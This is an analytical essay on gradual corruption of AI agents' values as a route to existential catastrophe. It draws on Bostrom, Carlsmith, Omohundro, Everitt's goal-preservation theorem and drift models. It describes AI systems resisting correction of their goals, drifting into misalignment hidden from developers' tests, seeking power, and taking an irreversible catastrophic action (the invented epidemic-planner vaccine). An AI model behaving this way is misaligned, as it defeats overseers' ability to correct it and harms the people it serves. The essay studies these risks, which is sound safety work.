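# Gradual corruption of an agent's values as a route to catastrophe

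## The claim and the standard picture it departs from

The gradual corruption of values is a proposed route to existential catastrophe in which an agent starts with acceptable aims, loses them in steps too small to alarm anyone, and eventually does harm from which humanity cannot recover. The agent may be an AI system, a series of systems that each build or train the next, or a group of people such as a government. Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI instead assumes that the machine has the wrong goal from the day it is switched on.

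In a hypothetical case, a group of countries has an AI system plan their response to epidemics, and its designers succeed in making it want people to be healthy and to have a say in their medical treatment. In its second year, a public consultation delays a vaccine by six weeks, and several thousand people die. The system starts to give consultation slightly less weight when time is short. Its overseers read about the change and approve it, since most of them had drawn the same lesson. A few years later, the system begins to rely on forecasts of what the public would answer, because these have nearly always been right. Later still, it settles for a forecast that people will be content afterwards. The next version learns from the old one's records and picks up the habit of not asking the public, but not the old system's reluctance to skip that step.

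In the fifteenth year, the system releases a contagious vaccine that protects against almost every infection. As the system had predicted, the vaccine also removes most of the curiosity and ambition from whoever catches it, and from their children. Everybody catches it, infections fall close to zero, and nobody has the drive left to look for a way to reverse the loss. The system would have refused this plan if someone had proposed it in its first year.

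### Agents, values and drift

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the outside world, hold beliefs about it and act in whatever ways they believe will best achieve those goals. A language model by itself fits this description only loosely. It fits better inside a program that takes an objective from a user, carries out the model's plans and returns the results to the model. A company or a ministry also fits, on a generous reading of "beliefs".

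The system in year fifteen may or may not count as the same agent as the one in year one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) suggested that software minds which copy themselves and swap memories might, for some purposes, be easier to tell apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. By that standard, a complete change of values replaces one agent with another. The gradual claim is compatible with either view, because it requires only that the job, and the power and trust that come with it, carry over from stage to stage.

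An agent's *values* are the things it wants for their own sake. Philosophers also call them final goals, and contrast them with instrumental goals, which an agent wants because they lead to something else. Agents often change their instrumental goals, and should. For example, someone might switch from the bus to the train while still wanting to get to work.

*Value drift* is a change over time in an agent's values, whether or not anyone intended it. The entry *Value drift* on the forum LessWrong applies the term to people as well as machines, and its AI example is a system that starts to interpret its goals differently as it learns. Such a system may have changed its beliefs about what its goal requires, or it may have come to pursue a different goal, and only the second is a change in values. The two can look exactly alike from outside, which is one reason an overseer might accept the change.

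Drift need not be bad, and *corruption* of values is drift that is bad by some stated standard. Two possible standards are the agent's earlier values and what it would endorse after informed reflection, and these can disagree. *Value drift threat models*, a LessWrong post about AI systems that build their own successors, gives the example of societies that had thought slavery just and came to find it abhorrent. That change was a loss by their earlier values, but almost nobody now would call it corruption. The worry in the post is that an AI system could notice its concern for humans fading and take this for the same sort of moral progress. The two standards presumably agree in the epidemic case, and such cases are the easiest to use when asking whether the route is possible at all.

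An *existential catastrophe* has to be permanent. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, to use Bostrom's example, would be extremely horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, and the people in the epidemic case are in excellent health even though they have lost nearly everything they might have gone on to do.

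### A machine with the wrong goal from the outset

The 2002 paper also contains a short version of a story that recurs in much later work on AI. Somebody builds the first superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, and mistakenly gives it the wrong goals. When asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The goal is wrong from the start, the machine acquires resources as a means to that goal, and nobody is strong enough to stop it.

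Views of this kind usually rest on two theses, as Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), points out, and *The Superintelligent Will* gave both of them their usual form. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any degree of intelligence could go together with almost any goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in existence and getting hold of resources, because these help with almost anything. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, and by itself it does not make a bad goal likely. (Kasirzadeh's own concern is to set such "decisive" routes to catastrophe beside "accumulative" ones, on which smaller harms weaken society until it collapses.)

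Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the story into six premises, each of them conditional on those before it and all of them dated to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over humans would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
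3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power, with very costly results.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent, while calling the figure subjective and highly unstable. The wording allows for a system whose objectives go wrong later, but the argument is mainly about the difficulty of building a sound system and people deploying one that is already flawed.

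Thorstad (2026) criticises this model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that the instrumental convergence thesis joins two claims that need separate support: that power would help agents reach their goals, and that they will therefore pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The case for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish this. Tarsney is a little more favourable to the model. Using formal decision theory, he finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, though it is perhaps of limited use for prediction, since one often cannot rank an agent's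 options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. The idea predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The bank robbery example also helps explain the gradual claim. Thorstad has other values that outweigh the money, so he doesn't rob the bank. The gradual claim is about an agent that starts with scruples like his, which then gradually weaken.

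The two accounts also put the danger at different times. The standard argument, in Tarsney's reconstruction, relies on how hard it is to be confident, before an agent's first deployment, that training has removed its bad tendencies. An agent that drifts later could pass even a perfect test at that point. On the standard account, an agent's behaviour may also change overnight because its circumstances have changed, while its values stay fixed. Bostrom describes a machine that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. It cooperates with humans while this gets more decimals calculated, and turns on them as soon as destroying them would get more. An observer who saw only the behaviour, good for years and then terrible, could not tell this from corruption.

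### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's 2002 paper also contains the gradual idea, a few sections after the mathematical machine. He sorts existential risks into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". He defines the classes in terms of *posthumanity*, his term for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

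- **Bangs.** A relatively sudden disaster, whether an accident or a deliberate act, wipes out intelligent life from Earth. Nuclear war is one of his candidates.
- **Crunches.** Human life goes on in some form, but something permanently stops humanity from reaching posthumanity. Exhausted natural resources might do it.
- **Shrieks.** Humanity does reach some form of posthumanity, and it covers only an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable, for instance because one uploaded mind has taken over and arranged the world to suit itself.
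- **Whimpers.** A posthuman civilisation arises and then develops, gradually and irrevocably, to a point where the things we value have disappeared or survive only as a tiny fraction of what could have been.

The badly programmed superintelligence appears twice in this scheme, as a bang if it annihilates humankind and as a shriek if it takes over and imposes its faulty goals on a posthuman world. The whimpers include the case in which "our core values are eroded by evolutionary development". This happens through competition, because agents that spend part of their resources on things humans care about, but that bring no return, lose ground to agents that do not. Bostrom developed this argument further in 2004. The scenario is a precursor of the present claim, with the important difference that the population's values shift because some kinds of agent become rarer, without any individual having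 to change its mind. Both involve a slow loss with an early point of no return. Bostrom thought that near-term choices might start such a process, which could then be difficult or impossible to halt.

Gradual corruption could lead to more than one of the four classes, because they are defined by how things end rather than by what leads there. A system whose values had decayed over decades might kill everyone in an afternoon, which would be a bang. The epidemic case looks more like a crunch.

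Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced the four names with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Erosion by competition now falls under flawed realization, as one way a technologically mature civilisation could start in a good state that it cannot sustain. The paper also lists what humanity would need to steer its future wisely, including greater knowledge, coordination and technology, and values that "are not corrupted" in the process. That condition concerns human values, but *The Superintelligent Will* briefly considers a single machine, noting that the values of a digital mind copied from a human brain could easily become corrupted during the copying or in later operation and enhancement.

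Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (November 2025) stated the claim far more explicitly in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis says that an AI system that starts out aligned, meaning that it aims at what its developers intended, will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if the developers keep selecting for systems that look aligned on fixed and unreliable tests.

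Clymer and colleagues imagine a system, Agent-0, with a long-term memory that lets it do research for months. Sometimes it thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values, and sometimes it notices that its attitude to, say, democracy has shifted but doesn't know why. Developers train away the misalignment they can detect, while the misalignment they can't detect stays in the population and becomes more common. Clymer and colleagues think their hypothesis is probably false for the language-model agents of the time. They leave it open for more powerful systems, though overall they guess that it will prove either inaccurate or unproblematic.

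### The argument in five premises

Laid out in the manner of Carlsmith's report, the gradual argument runs like this:

1. The agent's values can change after it has begun to act.
2. The agent refuses no single change, and its overseers catch none.
3. The changes add up, so that the final values lie far from the first ones.
4. The agent has great power, or gains it along the way.
5. Acting on the changed values with that power, the agent produces a catastrophe that nobody can undo.

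The last two have close counterparts in the standard model. The first three replace one assumption in that model, that the goal was wrong from the start. The gradual argument therefore requires more assumptions, but it still applies if developers solve the main problem that the standard model describes.

Each premise can fail independently, and the argument fails if any one does. An agent's values might not change, because drift has very little to build on in a model that keeps no memory between tasks and that nobody retrains. If they do start to change, either refusal by the agent or detection by its overseers would be enough to stop the process. The agent has a reason to protect its goals, because a later self with different ones would not pursue them. Overseers might compare the system with its original version as well as with last month's. One check at the beginning will probably not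 suffice, however, as *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) concludes. In its experiments, AI agents writing software tended to break their instructions more often as time went on, particularly under pressure, but the experiments measured behaviour, which can change without any change in values.

Clymer and colleagues question a step in their own argument, that random changes to an agent's values would add up to hidden misalignment. Alignment and misalignment that stays hidden from every test are both very specific conditions, so random changes would tend to lead from the first to the second only if there were some asymmetry between them. They suggest that many more goals might be compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, but say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this. They cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero as evidence against it, because its written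 reasoning appears mostly benign even though its makers did not train it to be harmless or honest.

Many corrupted agents lack the power to cause a catastrophe. If the epidemic planner could only write recommendations, its later versions would have produced appalling reports that ministers could ignore. But the premise about power does not require the agent to seek it. In the invented case, governments give the planner power because its early results are good. Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking do not rule this out.

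Another of his examples bears on the final premise. A system that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would, strictly speaking, be misaligned. Its values could drift considerably further in that direction and do little harm beyond wasting money on tea. For a catastrophe to occur, pursuing the changed values must destroy something essential, and every attempt to repair the damage must fail, including attempts by other powerful agents who kept their values.

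The probability that all five premises hold is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. For illustration, five premises at 80 per cent each give about 33 per cent, and five at 50 per cent each give about 3 per cent. The premises can fail separately, but they are not statistically independent, and they depend on one another most where power is involved. A more capable agent is more likely to end up with a great deal of power. It is also better able to notice that its values are shifting, to stop the shift if it wants to, and to hide the shift from its overseers.

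## Why an agent would let its own values change

If an agent has a strong enough reason to protect its goals, it would refuse the first step, and the gradual argument would then fail at its second premise.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect the system's *utility function*, the rule that gives each outcome a number according to how much the system wants it. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his lecture on the paper, describes an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists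 attempts to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

In Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. He expects that taking it would lead him to kill people, which he doesn't want. He doesn't need any special attachment to his own character to reach this conclusion.

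Omohundro allowed for exceptions in which an agent would change its own values. An agent with a bulky utility function might delete a part it never expects to use. An agent might also make itself actually want revenge and reveal this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. Bostrom adds that other agents may care what an agent's goals are, which gives it a reason to change them. Omohundro's 2013 piece also describes a very poor system that might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a criminal one that might adopt law-abiding goals to avoid prison. Such agents give up some of their goals to protect the rest. Omohundro considered these situations rare and artificial, but a commercial AI system may always be in one, since its developers decide whether it keeps running and have views about its goals.

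### A theorem about goal preservation

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. At each step, their agent does something in the world and chooses the *policy* it will follow next. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far. (In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, which determines its policy.) The agent can rewrite itself in almost any way at any time. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate this ability, because if even such an agent leaves its goals alone, one with fewer opportunities to change them will too.

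The agent's utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts for less than the one before by a factor γ, which is also between 0 and 1. After a history *h*, it values an action *a* as follows:

Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ V(h′, π′) ]

Here *h′* is the history one step later, *u* is the agent's current utility function, and *π′* is the policy that the action installs. *V* is the value, still measured by *u*, of everything that happens after *h′* if *π′* makes the choices. *E* is the average over what the agent thinks might happen. Everitt and colleagues use the term *realistic* for an agent that values actions this way, and compare it with two other kinds of agent.

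| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later choices to follow | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | its present utility function | the modified policy | avoids harmful changes |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent |
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have by then | either policy | wants a goal that is easier to satisfy |

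In one example, a program plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward at each step. A bug lets it type a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and that good play earns 0.5 per step and careless play 0.1. Playing well forever is then worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The hedonistic agent expects to rate every step at 1 after the command, for a total of 10, so it types the command. The realistic agent expects that its later self would stop caring about winning and earn a total of 1, so it leaves the bug alone. The ignorant agent believes it would play equally well either way, so it values both options at 5 and might type the command because it is indifferent between them.

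According to the theorem, if the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later gives itself will pick actions worth exactly as much, by its first utility function, as those the first policy would have picked. In symbols, Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)) at every time *t*, for every history *h* that the agent's own choices can lead to.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has chosen perfectly so far and considers a policy that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so installing that policy is strictly worse than keeping the original. The agent therefore rejects it, so its next choice is also perfect, and the same reasoning applies to each later choice. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, if the result acts equally well by the original standard.

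The result depends on several conditions:

- The agent knows which of its actions will change it, and foresees how the changed agent will behave.
- It judges the future by its present utility function.
- Its first policy is optimal, which requires perfect reasoning.
- Neither its utility function nor what it observes next depends on whether it has modified itself.
- The agent makes the changes itself.

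The fourth condition excludes cases where someone pays the agent to change its values, or threatens it if it doesn't, because its observations would then depend on the change. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of Omohundro's and Bostrom's exceptions. The last condition excludes cases where developers retrain a system.

Goal preservation also protects bad goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct an initial utility function they specified wrongly. If the designers let its utility function change as it learns what people value, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Developers therefore have good reasons to build systems that don't preserve their goals. But a system that accepts correction will also accept mistaken corrections, which its overseers then have to notice.

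Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can drop a goal without neglecting the means to any goal it has. The agent pursues the goal until dropping it, and after that no longer has that goal to neglect.

In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replies with a version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and has just made sure there won't be one.

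The reply seems right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue regardless of what she will want by then. One of the paper's authors accepts in the same discussion that AI systems might well have goals of this kind, and maintains only that instrumental rationality does not guarantee that they will. If so, whether an agent meets the second condition depends on how its developers happened to build it, and an otherwise rational agent could fail to meet it.

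### Changes the agent does not notice

An agent can refuse only the changes it foresees. Everitt and colleagues include accidents in their examples of self-modification, such as a Mars rover running into a rock and damaging its computer. The damage changes the rover's policy without the rover having decided to change it. In their proofs, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows how its actions will affect it, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

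Noticing a change in one's values also requires some idea of what they were. Omohundro observes that the first builders of such systems may leave the goals implicit in an algorithm, and he expects a capable system to work out what they are before it alters anything. Until then, it may mistake a change of goal for an improvement in efficiency. Bostrom suspects that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what they are.

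Ordinary learning is harder to guard against, because the agent never does anything it would recognise as self-modification. Everitt and colleagues do not count learning as self-modification, on the grounds that a policy already determines how the agent will respond to whatever it experiences. An optimal policy contains only good responses, but a suboptimal one might include a response that makes the agent a little more callous after each emergency.

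The epidemic planner lost its reluctance to skip consultation in this way, between one version and the next. Neither version decided to drop that reluctance, so neither faced a decision it could have refused to make.

### Small changes, each worth its price

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* makes Gandhi's choice harder. Gandhi turns down $1 million to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. He would still be a pacifist, and the money might save lives, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again and again.

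The original Gandhi might, after careful thought, take five pills. At 95 per cent he can still be certain of acting on his principles, and he has $5 million to give away. But the 95 per cent Gandhi, who minds murder slightly less, decides whether to take the sixth pill. Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable becoming 5 per cent more murderous, but no more. The 95 per cent Gandhi therefore aims for 90, the 90 per cent Gandhi aims for 85, and so on, with none of them making what he himself would call a mistake. After twenty rounds, Gandhi has taken a hundred pills, earned $100 million and started killing everyone he sees.

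This does not contradict the theorem, because the story violates two of its conditions. Someone pays Gandhi to change, and he assumes, as the ignorant agent does, that he will still want to enforce his limit of five pills after taking them. If he foresaw the whole sequence, he would see that he was choosing between no pills and a hundred, and he would refuse the first pill. Alexander finds that answer odd too, since it means turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that might never affect anything Gandhi did.

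His remedy is to set a limit in advance, which he calls a Schelling fence. The name comes from *Schelling point*, which he uses to mean an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear an oath to stop after five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

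Gandhi has to set the limit while he still has the values it protects. The 95 per cent Gandhi would gladly set a limit at 90, and he would be just as sincere about it. The pills must also not affect whatever enforces the limit. An oath works only if he keeps caring about oaths, and the friend must not be taking the pills too. The penalty must also be large enough to deter him. By Alexander's rule, the 95 per cent Gandhi is willing to take five more pills for another $5 million, so the threat of losing possessions he values at $3 million would not stop him.

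The limit must also be easy to recognise. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night, when ten more minutes always seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep. Midnight works as a limit because it stands out, and someone who plays past it has no equally obvious place to stop before morning. Gandhi can count his pills, but nobody can measure an AI system's values in a comparable way. A limit on the system's conduct might be easier to enforce than a limit on its values. The epidemic planner's overseers could have checked whether it obeyed "Never release a vaccine without asking the public", but not whether it obeyed "give public consultation enough weight".

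Not every first step leads to a second. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without trouble, presumably because tradition has turned this exception to free speech into a new dividing line. He thinks a slope is slippery when a step affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later ones.

His example of lost ability is a country with 51 small religions, each with 1 per cent of the population, and 49 per cent atheists who hate them all. If the other believers let the government ban three of the religions, only 48 per cent remain to resist the atheists' 49 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. A step may also make the next one easier, which the legal scholar Eugene Volokh calls a cost-lowering slippery slope in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. For example, once the epidemic planner has a reliable forecast of public opinion, it saves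 weeks by skipping the consultation and seems to lose nothing.

### Changes that look like moral learning

Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, but he might listen to an argument. An agent that knows it understands its own values imperfectly should be open to revising its view of them, and Bostrom thinks people obviously want to be able to do this. He also mentions agents that have a final goal of coming to care about something, such as a person who wants to become compassionate. Wanting to preserve its goals gives neither kind of agent a reason to resist, because the change appears to serve the goals it already has.

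Developers could give an AI system the fixed goal of doing what people would want on reflection, and let it learn what that is. The goal would stay the same while the system's beliefs about it changed, so the system would have no reason to stop learning. But bad evidence could change what the system tried to do, much as Gandhi's pills would change his values. A system that learned mainly from people who had grown used to its decisions might conclude that they wanted more decisions like those.

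The vaccine delay in the epidemic case shows how learning and corruption can become mixed. The planner learned that consulting people can lead to deaths. It could have used this fact while still caring about consultation as much as before, perhaps by asking people in advance what they would accept in an emergency. The fact is no reason to care less about whether people have a say. If the planner learned the fact and came to care less at the same time, its overseers might well have approved both changes because the first was sensible.

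An agent could ask whether it would have reached its new view even if that view were false, though this helps only if it still wants to know the answer. The answer should worry it when the new view is also convenient, as it was for the planner, which could act faster with fewer people in its way.

### Means that become ends

People usually want money at first for what it can buy, but some come to want it for its own sake. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside call this *intrinsification* in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and suggest that it could also happen to AI agents. If a condition regularly accompanies reward during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, the agent might come to want that condition for its own sake.

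An agent might see no threat to its goals in coming to value a means for its own sake. As long as the means still serves the end, the agent will behave much as it did before. It may even decide faster, since it no longer has to work out each time why the means is worth having. The change matters once the means stops serving the end, and by then the agent may no longer care enough about the end to undo it.

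Omohundro's chess robot has an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its makers tell it to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing. That robot has the wrong goal from the start. A robot that at first wanted to win games, and checked the register only to track its progress, could end up with the same goal through intrinsification, by coming to value a high count for its own sake.

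An agent may even welcome a new final value that it foresees. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, although they may not like children at the time. He suggests that the person may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which includes this change in values.

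The danger of intrinsification depends on which means the agent comes to value as an end. Power is an obvious candidate because it helps with many goals. An agent that wants authority in order to stop an epidemic has a reason to hand it back afterwards, but it loses that reason if it comes to want authority for its own sake. Experimenters have looked for AI agents that come to treat means as ends, but an agent that keeps pursuing a means may just mistakenly believe that it still works.

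### Which changes are corruption

Each of these processes could also improve an agent. A cruel ruler might become kinder in steps too small to notice, or start being merciful for the sake of his reputation and come to value mercy itself. The history of opinion about slavery shows how three standards for telling corruption from improvement differ.

The simplest way to judge whether an agent's values have been corrupted is to compare them with its earlier values. This is easiest for a machine whose developers examined it carefully at the start, since they can compare the present system with the one they approved. But the result depends on when the comparison starts. Slavery had largely died out in England by about 1200, yet in the seventeenth century English colonists built whole economies on it. Their acceptance of slavery was a corruption if judged by the values of 1500, but abolition was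 also a corruption if judged by the values of 1700.

Another standard is what the agent would endorse after informed reflection. Many defences of slavery relied on false beliefs about enslaved people and on never having to listen to them. If its defenders had known the facts and had time to think, many would presumably have changed their minds, so abolition does much better by this standard. But someone who knew all the facts and whose cruel values were consistent might still defend slavery.

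This standard also has to specify who does the reflecting. A Gandhi who has taken fifty pills might reflect for years and still be glad he took them. It seems better to ask the agent as it was before the change, after telling it everything that happened later. In its first year, the epidemic planner would have refused the final plan, and nothing suggests that more information would have changed its mind.

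Moral truths, if they exist, provide a third standard. By that standard, slavery was wrong even when most people approved of it, the colonists made a terrible error, and abolition corrected it. Most people want to say this about slavery, and it doesn't depend on anyone's starting point. But the standard is very hard to use, because people disagree about whether moral truths exist, and an agent's intelligence would not show that it had found them. Bostrom argues that an agent could be superb at planning and still be unable to understand some moral facts, even if those facts motivate everyone who fully understands them.

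The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people worried about the values of future AI systems should notice how much human values change. Our distant ancestors would probably dislike many of our values, and our descendants' values will probably keep changing, with or without AI. On this view, wanting future generations to keep our present values is partly wanting to control people who will have values of their own.

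Hanson is right that a change in values is not, by itself, evidence of corruption. But even if values often change, not every change is acceptable, and an ancestor horrified by later values could sometimes be responding to a real loss. Past changes also left some people who disagreed and could argue for going back. If every powerful agent drifted in the same direction at once, there might be no such people.

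Carlsmith raises a related worry in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). If a slight difference in values is reason enough to distrust a powerful AI system, it may also be a reason to distrust other people, whose values would probably not all match one's own even after long reflection. Someone who followed this reasoning to the end might try to take control of the future from everyone else. That seems a good reason not to make preserving one's own values the aim. The claim that gradual corruption could lead to catastrophe doesn't depend on that aim, because people with quite different values can agree that some changes would be terrible, and can be especially careful about changes that nobody could later reverse.

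A society that had perfected goal preservation in 1700 might still have slaves today. The epidemic planner would also have prevented moral progress, by releasing a vaccine that removed people's curiosity and, with it, much of their ability to question inherited values.

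## How small changes add up, and when they are corrected

The third premise of the gradual argument is that changes too small to alarm anyone can still add up to a large change in an agent's values. A few simple models show how much this depends on whether the changes cancel out and whether anything reverses them. The numbers in these models are illustrative because nobody knows how fast a powerful AI system's values would drift.

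### Some toy models

Suppose an AI system repeatedly hands its work over to a new version, and a value, such as respect for consent, either survives each handover or disappears for good. If the value survives each handover with probability 0.99, it survives 100 of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the probability is 0.999 each time, its chance of surviving all 100 is about 0.90. A reviewer would have to watch hundreds of handovers to tell these two probabilities apart.

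A system may also need several values at once. If it has ten essential values, and each independently survives a handover with probability 0.999, all ten survive with probability 0.99. After 100 handovers, the chance that the system still has all ten is 0.37.

An agent's values can also weaken gradually. In a simple model, a single number measures how far the values have moved from where they began, and each step changes that number by 1, up or down at random. Many of these changes cancel out, so the typical distance from the start (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of steps. It is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000.

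A steady push of 0.1 per step in one direction also moves the values by 10 in 100 steps, but it moves them by 1,000 in 10,000 steps because the steps never cancel out. The push would be hard to notice if it were mixed with random changes ten times its size, but over a long enough period it would still account for almost all of the movement.

Suppose the agent or its overseers remove a tenth of the existing deviation before each new change arrives. The steady push then takes the values no further than 1, because at that distance each correction removes 0.1, exactly as much as the push adds. The total effect of the random changes also levels off. Each correction multiplies the variance, which is the square of the typical distance, by 0.9² = 0.81, and each new change adds 1. The variance therefore settles at 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, which makes the typical distance about 2.3.

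| Kind of change | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 10,000 steps | Limit if someone removes a tenth of the deviation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, size 1 | about 10 | about 100 | about 2.3 |
| Steady push of 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |

Even a correction that removed only one hundredth of the deviation at each step would eventually limit the deviation from random changes to about 7 and the deviation from the push to 10. A weak correction is therefore enough to keep values from drifting without limit, provided that it never stops and that it grows with the deviation.

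But correcting an agent's values doesn't undo what the agent did before the correction. If a lost value in the handover model has a one in ten chance of coming back at each later handover, the system will have that value about 91 per cent of the time in the long run. The chance that it never loses the value during the first 100 handovers is still only 0.37. Getting the value back later would matter little if a single version without it could do something irreversible.

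Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted a model of corrected drift to conversations with language models. In one of their tasks, a language model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while it received new instructions to be more conversational and add personal anecdotes. At each turn, they measured how far its probabilities for the next words differed from those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, which they used as the standard for keeping to the original goal. They assumed that this difference, *D*, changes by an average of *a* + *bD* from one turn to the next. If *b* is negative, *D* should settle at −*a*/*b*, where the average change is zero. For a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, this level was about 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when they reminded the model of its original instructions.

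Dongre and colleagues conclude that this kind of drift levels off and that reminders reduce it. The drift did not keep growing over the eight turns of the task, but this is weak evidence that anything corrected it. Most of the fitted values of *b* were close to −1. If *b* is exactly −1, each difference equals *a* plus some noise, whatever the previous difference was, so there is no carried-over deviation to correct. But in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated level of drift rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The experiment also measured departures from an instruction, which Dongre and colleagues distinguish from departures from intended values.

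### A theorem about imperfect agents

Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent has no reason to make itself worse by its own standards. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent's reasoning is very slightly imperfect.

The model is the same, with a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount factor γ. The most utility the agent can get from any step onwards, discounted to that step, is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99.

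The number ε measures the agent's imperfection. An *ε-optimizer* makes a choice worth at most ε less than the best one available, counting everything the agent can expect to follow from each choice. The theorem requires this only at the first step.

Under these assumptions, the agent that takes over at step *t* may do worse than the original agent would have done from there, by an average of up to:

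min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

To prove this, suppose the modified agent will collect δ less than the original would have, counting from step *t*. Seen from step 1, this loss is *t* − 1 steps in the future, so it is discounted to γ^(t−1) δ. The agent's total expected loss, seen from step 1, is at most ε, so γ^(t−1) δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε / γ^(t−1). The second term in the formula caps the loss at the most an agent could lose.

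Tětek and colleagues also consider an agent that reasons perfectly but has slightly wrong values, with a utility function that is off by at most ε at each step. This error can make the best plan look worse, and a bad plan look better, by ε per step. The agent may then choose a plan that is worse by up to 2ε per step, for a total loss of at most 2ε / (1 − γ). The loss doesn't grow, because a perfect reasoner preserves its slightly wrong values exactly.

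With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the two limits develop as follows.

| Counting from step | Most that an imperfect optimizer may lose | Most that a perfect optimizer with slightly wrong values may lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 301 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 501 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 701 | 11 | 2 |
| 901 | 85 | 2 |
| 918 | 100 | 2 |

Both columns use the same ε, but for the imperfect optimizer it is a loss over the agent's whole future, while for the other agent it is an error that recurs at every step. The imperfect optimizer's limit therefore starts out 200 times lower. An overseer who could compare the limits only at step 1 would reasonably choose the imperfect optimizer, but would have the worse guarantee from about step 529 onwards.

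Unlike an initial mistake, gradual corruption can cause a loss that grows over time. The loss stays the same if the designers get the values slightly wrong but the agent is otherwise perfect. If they get the values right but the agent sometimes chooses badly, including when it chooses how to change itself, the loss can grow until nothing is left. The loss from an agent with both faults could be as large as the two combined, but only the part due to bad choices would grow.

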